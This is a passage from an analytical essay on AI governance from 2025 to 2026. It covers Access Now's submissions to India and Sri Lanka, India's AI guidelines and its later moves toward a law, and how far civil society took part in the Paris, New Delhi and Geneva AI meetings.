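Chima's comments to India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology in March 2025 were milder. The ministry's draft report on AI governance had recommended voluntary commitments by industry. In Access Now's comments, Chima, Narayan and Maheshwari suggested ways to improve these commitments rather than telling the ministry to drop them.

They wanted industry groups to be required to consult outsiders while drafting the commitments, which would remain voluntary, because companies working alone would miss risks that other people knew about. They also asked companies to give security researchers a way to report flaws, and users a similar way to report errors. They welcomed the report's proposals for regular transparency reports and peer review.

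The report proposed voluntary disclosures about what AI systems were for, but the three asked for these to be "mandatory and not optional for government actors". Government is a sensible place to start, since people can usually avoid a company's chatbot but not the office that pays their pension.

They objected most firmly to the effect of traceability on encryption. The report had mentioned traceability as a tool against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. A platform would trace a message by giving each user an identifier and following the chain of people who forwarded the message. A company whose service is end-to-end encrypted, so that only the sender and recipient can read a message, would have to redesign the system and give up the privacy its users rely on. Chima and his colleagues recommended better reporting tools and ways to verify where a file came from.

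The comments do not list uses to ban or include a no-deployment rule. Two months earlier, the same three people had signed Access Now's submission to Sri Lanka, in which they asked for bans and a legal framework to hold companies accountable. They also wanted a Sri Lankan law requiring public bodies to disclose each AI system, its purpose, the people it affected and how far a human controlled its decisions, and they cited the AI registers of Helsinki and Amsterdam. The three probably tailored each submission to what that government had proposed, since Chima is unlikely to have changed his mind between January and March.

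### India's guidelines and the case for a lighter approach

The Indian ministry received more than 2,500 submissions on the draft, and in July 2025 it appointed a committee to review them and write the final version. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the committee. Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) concluded in *India AI Governance Guidelines* that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage.

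Several of Ravindran and colleagues' recommendations resemble what Chima and his colleagues had asked for. Companies should publish transparency reports and give people an easy way to complain, in several languages. A national database should collect reports of harm from individuals as well as organisations, and companies should be able to report their own failures without fear of penalties. Ravindran and colleagues acknowledged that tracing AI-generated content poses a risk to citizens' privacy, but they did not exempt encrypted services.

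They did not recommend compulsory disclosure for government agencies or compulsory consultation on voluntary commitments. Their proposed AI Governance Group would consist of ministries, regulators and government advisers, with no seats for civil society. Competitors and civil society could "observe and report violations", which is useful but falls far short of helping to write the rules.

The committee made a reasonable case for the lighter approach. India wants AI to raise productivity and to reach people who need services by voice or in their own language, and heavy rules might slow this. Its regulators have limited capacity, and many harms are already illegal, such as using a deepfake to impersonate someone. Regulators could also learn what works from voluntary measures before making anything binding, and the committee expected some measures to become compulsory as the industry matured.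 CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, also supported self-regulation, provided that the government actively encouraged it.

The committee did look for gaps in the law. For example, software that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus and so help people carry out illegal sex-selective abortions. A review of how AI might defeat an existing protection is close to what Chima wanted. He and Vakau had also told Taiwan that existing laws applied to AI, but concluded that governments should strengthen and add to them.

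The argument from existing law is weakened because some of that law was not yet fully in effect. The committee cited India's data protection act as the safeguard against the use of personal data without consent, but the act takes full effect only on 13 May 2027, as Nadkarni (2026) noted in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. A database of harms that relies on companies to report themselves may also contain little.

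In December, the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) stated that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", but by February the Press Information Bureau (2026) was stressing that they put innovation ahead of restraint. Only regulators acting under other laws, not the guidelines themselves, can stop a deployment.

Within months, the government was moving towards a law after all. In April 2026, a new official body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to argue for a single legal framework for AI companies (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). In June, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India needed a new law specific to AI. In July, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said existing laws had dealt with the first problems but might not be enough for later ones (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new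 AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

Much of the pressure came from deepfakes and cyberattacks. Nadkarni reported that India's central bank gave banks until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI. Worry about the most capable models therefore seems to have helped the case for binding rules in India. That would count against Access Now's 2024 argument that such worries distract governments from regulation.

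In October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month on AI safety, deepfakes and harm to users, according to The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). On 24 October the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that consultations on the law would begin in the coming weeks.

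## Paris, New Delhi and Geneva, 2025–2026: who takes part in AI governance

India's guidelines proposed a governing group without civil society members. Access Now similarly complained that civil society could comment on decisions at the international meetings but had little part in making them.

### Paris: good intentions, few invitations

The third AI summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France named it the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its own a safety summit. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) records participants from over 100 countries, including civil society and researchers as well as governments and companies.

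Access Now that week called the summit "a missed opportunity", the phrase used in the open letter about Bletchley. But it welcomed Current AI, a new initiative to fund "public interest AI" that would be transparent, accountable and open to more of the world. It also thought that the summit statement, with its commitments to human rights, transparency and sustainability, "had the right intentions", though it found no tangible action in the statement and blamed geopolitics.

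Access Now attended the main summit with some of its partners, particularly those in the EU. It complained that the organisers had invited few other civil society groups, especially from the Global Majority (the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, and their diasporas), and that speakers from technology companies seemed to have priority. It also wrote that the summit had left no meaningful room to discuss how to anchor safeguards in human rights law. A new Coalition for Sustainable AI was non-binding and unfunded, which Access Now thought weakened it from the outset.

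Just before the summit opened, Damini Satija of Amnesty International complained that the organisers had not supported human rights advocates who needed visas to enter France. Satija did not say how many people this had kept away. Attending might not have given them much influence. Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, an American research group, were delegates and still wrote that industry and governments were setting the terms of the AI race in closed-door talks elsewhere.

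Access Now's best argument was that the summit fell below a standard governments had already accepted. In its resolutions, the UN General Assembly had opposed AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", which is close to Access Now's own test for a ban. But the resolutions are non-binding recommendations, and less than five months earlier Access Now had itself criticised two of them for leaving out military AI.

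### New Delhi: who got in and what governments signed

By most measures, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, from 16 to 20 February 2026, was more open. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) write in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the Indian government set up working groups, accredited civil society events, put some of them on the main programme and let in the general public. They work for the Global Network Initiative, whose members include companies, academics and rights groups, and for a research centre at National Law University Delhi. Both organisations had put a lot of work into the summit, and the Global Network Initiative reported that they had helped 52 civil society leaders, mostly from the Global Majority, attend.

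Even so, Hickok and colleagues concluded that attending had given civil society little influence. On the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives, the organisers did not admit civil society. Throughout the week, the public panels had little connection to the governments' decisions. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but largely exclude it from setting the agenda.

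Ninety countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026). They took note of a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI projects for other countries to copy, and several sets of guidelines. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never the phrase "human rights". On security, the governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" alongside "appropriate policy frameworks".

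Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) describes strong civil society engagement on rights as "woefully absent from the start". That is too harsh a description of who attended, but a fair one of the declaration. Amnesty also pointed to India's own record. In 2024 it had documented an automated system in the state of Telangana that excluded thousands of people from food, income and housing support. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *AI-Enabled Hate and Repression as India Hosts AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists mass surveillance and the deletion of voters from electoral rolls as further harms from AI systems used by the Indian state.

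### Chima's remarks in New Delhi

Chima appears not to have commented publicly on Paris or Geneva, but he spoke in New Delhi on 20 February, on an AI and cybersecurity panel in the official programme. Access Now (2026), which organised the panel with the rights group Global Partners Digital, listed him as its Global Cybersecurity Lead.

Chima's own words were milder than Access Now's 2024 essay, which talked of science fiction. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Meets Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security* (2026), he thought too much of the debate had come from "very particular existential risk concerns which are still valid". He recalled Bletchley as a summit about AI interfering with nuclear facilities, with the *Terminator* films in the background. This was a caricature, since the roundtables there had also covered bias and elections.

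Chima expected attention to go first to businesses and to people with power or access to the media, while the systems that vulnerable people depend on, such as public welfare, would be fixed last. This alarmed him, and he wondered aloud, "maybe should we go slower?" The people who record AI incidents and the people who record cybersecurity incidents also use systems that do not connect, and he wanted Switzerland, as the next summit host, or the UN to take this up.

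Chima did defend some voluntary rules. He insisted that the non-binding norms states have agreed for their conduct in cyberspace were not useless, because they reflect an acceptance that the UN Charter and international law already apply there. He also criticised a company that had campaigned for a "digital Geneva Convention", arguing that the existing Geneva Conventions already cover digital attacks and that asking for a new one implies they don't. This suggests that he can accept voluntary commitments that reinforce binding law, but not ones that replace it. The New Delhi declaration does badly by that standard, since its signatories made voluntary promises without mentioning human rights law.

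Another panellist, Udbhav Tiwari of the encrypted messaging service Signal, doubted that binding law would help much. He argued that governments cannot regulate organisations into good cybersecurity because industry will capture the standards. His example was Microsoft Recall, which takes a screenshot every few seconds and so stores private messages and passwords. Microsoft improved the feature's security after public pressure. Tiwari is probably right that pressure can work faster than legislation, especially when it comes from banks and hospitals that buy a company's software. But Chima was worried about people applying for welfare, who have more need of a law because they aren't the software company's customers and can't threaten to buy from somebody else.

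### Did less talk of safety help human rights?

Human rights dropped out of the summit texts as the summits' themes moved from safety to action to impact. The governments at Bletchley had listed the protection of human rights among the issues they needed to address, and the Paris statement included a commitment to human rights, but the New Delhi declaration has none. Access Now argued in 2024 that talk of existential risk was crowding out human rights, but if that were so, rights should have gained ground as that talk faded.

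According to an opinion article in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, Bletchley was "undoubtedly an exclusive affair" but also the closest the summits had come to concrete government commitments with real requirements for companies. This is generous, since no law enforced what companies promised there or in Seoul. Outsiders could at least count how many companies had published the safety frameworks they promised.

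A few declarations are weak evidence, and much else changed between 2023 and 2026, including the American government and the amount of money in AI. Rights might have done even worse if safety had stayed at the top of the agenda, but the more likely explanation is that investment and access to technology took safety's place. Access Now partly foresaw this in its essay, where it also blamed the push for a fairer share of AI's benefits. That argument has held up better than the essay's argument about science fiction.

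### Geneva: a seat for every government

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, included more states than any of the summits. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations. The UN held it on the grounds that countries with advanced AI industries had shaped most of the existing rules, while those most exposed to the consequences had the least say.

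Government delegations do not necessarily represent the people their policies affect. A family in Telangana that loses its food ration because of a faulty algorithm has a complaint against Indian public authorities, which an Indian delegation is badly placed to press. The UN's consultation suggests that governments and other groups have different priorities. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency, reports on more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (the skills, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first.

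This ranking is a little awkward for Access Now too, since the other groups chose safety over human rights. But they may have understood "safety" broadly. Lourino Chemane, who leads Mozambique's work on a national AI strategy, had told a New Delhi session that his country understood safety as the protection of people, "not only systems", according to Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026).

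Franco Giandana Gigena, whose earlier work Chima and Vakau had adapted for Taiwan, spoke for Access Now in the session on human rights. In his statement (Access Now, 2026), he called for binding legal standards on surveillance technology and AI, and for a halt to AI tools that help armies and governments violate humanitarian and human rights law. He urged Global Majority countries and middle powers to pool their resources, and argued that people need "agency" as well as access. His choice of subjects mattered because warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the discussions, as Aneja and Gupta (2026) noted in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

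The meeting produced a chairs' summary and set a second Dialogue for May 2027 in New York. Aneja and Gupta of the research group Digital Futures Lab welcomed the wide consultation, in which more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they pointed out that the UN cannot turn such a discussion into enforceable commitments, and that the United States had largely stayed away.

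Five civil society coalitions published their own account in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They found that women and Indigenous Peoples were under-represented and that direct exchanges with governments were rare. They were also still asking for help with visas seventeen months after the Paris summit.

The coalitions also listed uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, including biometric mass surveillance, which Access Now has opposed for years, and AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, which companies had covered in their Seoul frameworks. The coalitions based both proposals on human rights law. Their list is good evidence that groups concerned with present harms can also address severe risks from advanced models.

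### The case for access

The hosts in New Delhi and Geneva had good reasons to put access first. Anne Marie Engtoft, Denmark's technology ambassador, told Chima's panel that 34 countries hold all of the world's computing power for AI. According to the ITU, 2.2 billion people are still offline. A government without computers or trained staff has to rely on foreign companies and can hardly inspect what they sell.

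Access to AI can also be a human rights claim. The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, which Chima and Vakau cited to Taiwan, includes a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. Rights advocates should care whether a farmer can get reliable advice in her own language, or a clinic can read scans without a specialist.

Aneja and Gupta objected that the UN treats wider access to AI as good in itself, and so avoids asking who profits or whether the technology works. The Telangana case supports their point, because the authorities there already had an automated system, and the people it excluded needed a way to challenge it. So although the need for access justifies much of the New Delhi agenda, it does not explain why the declaration leaves out human rights.

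### Does wider participation weaken agreements?

Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration and ninety endorsed the one in New Delhi. A text acceptable to the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Myanmar is unlikely to inconvenience any of them much. The United States and Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the Paris statement. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist and former member of a UN advisory body on AI, complained in New Delhi that the summit was "too big" and had too little real debate.

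But most of this dilution comes from adding governments, which can refuse to sign. Civil society groups have no such veto, and they sometimes improve a text. Maria Paz Canales of Global Partners Digital gave Chima's panel an example from the UN cybercrime treaty negotiations, in which Chima had also taken part. Many states had wanted to criminalize some kinds of expression when people used certain technologies to spread them. Civil society groups and sympathetic governments fought this and, by her account, succeeded. Such consultation takes time and money, but it may prevent a bad rule that would take much longer to repeal.
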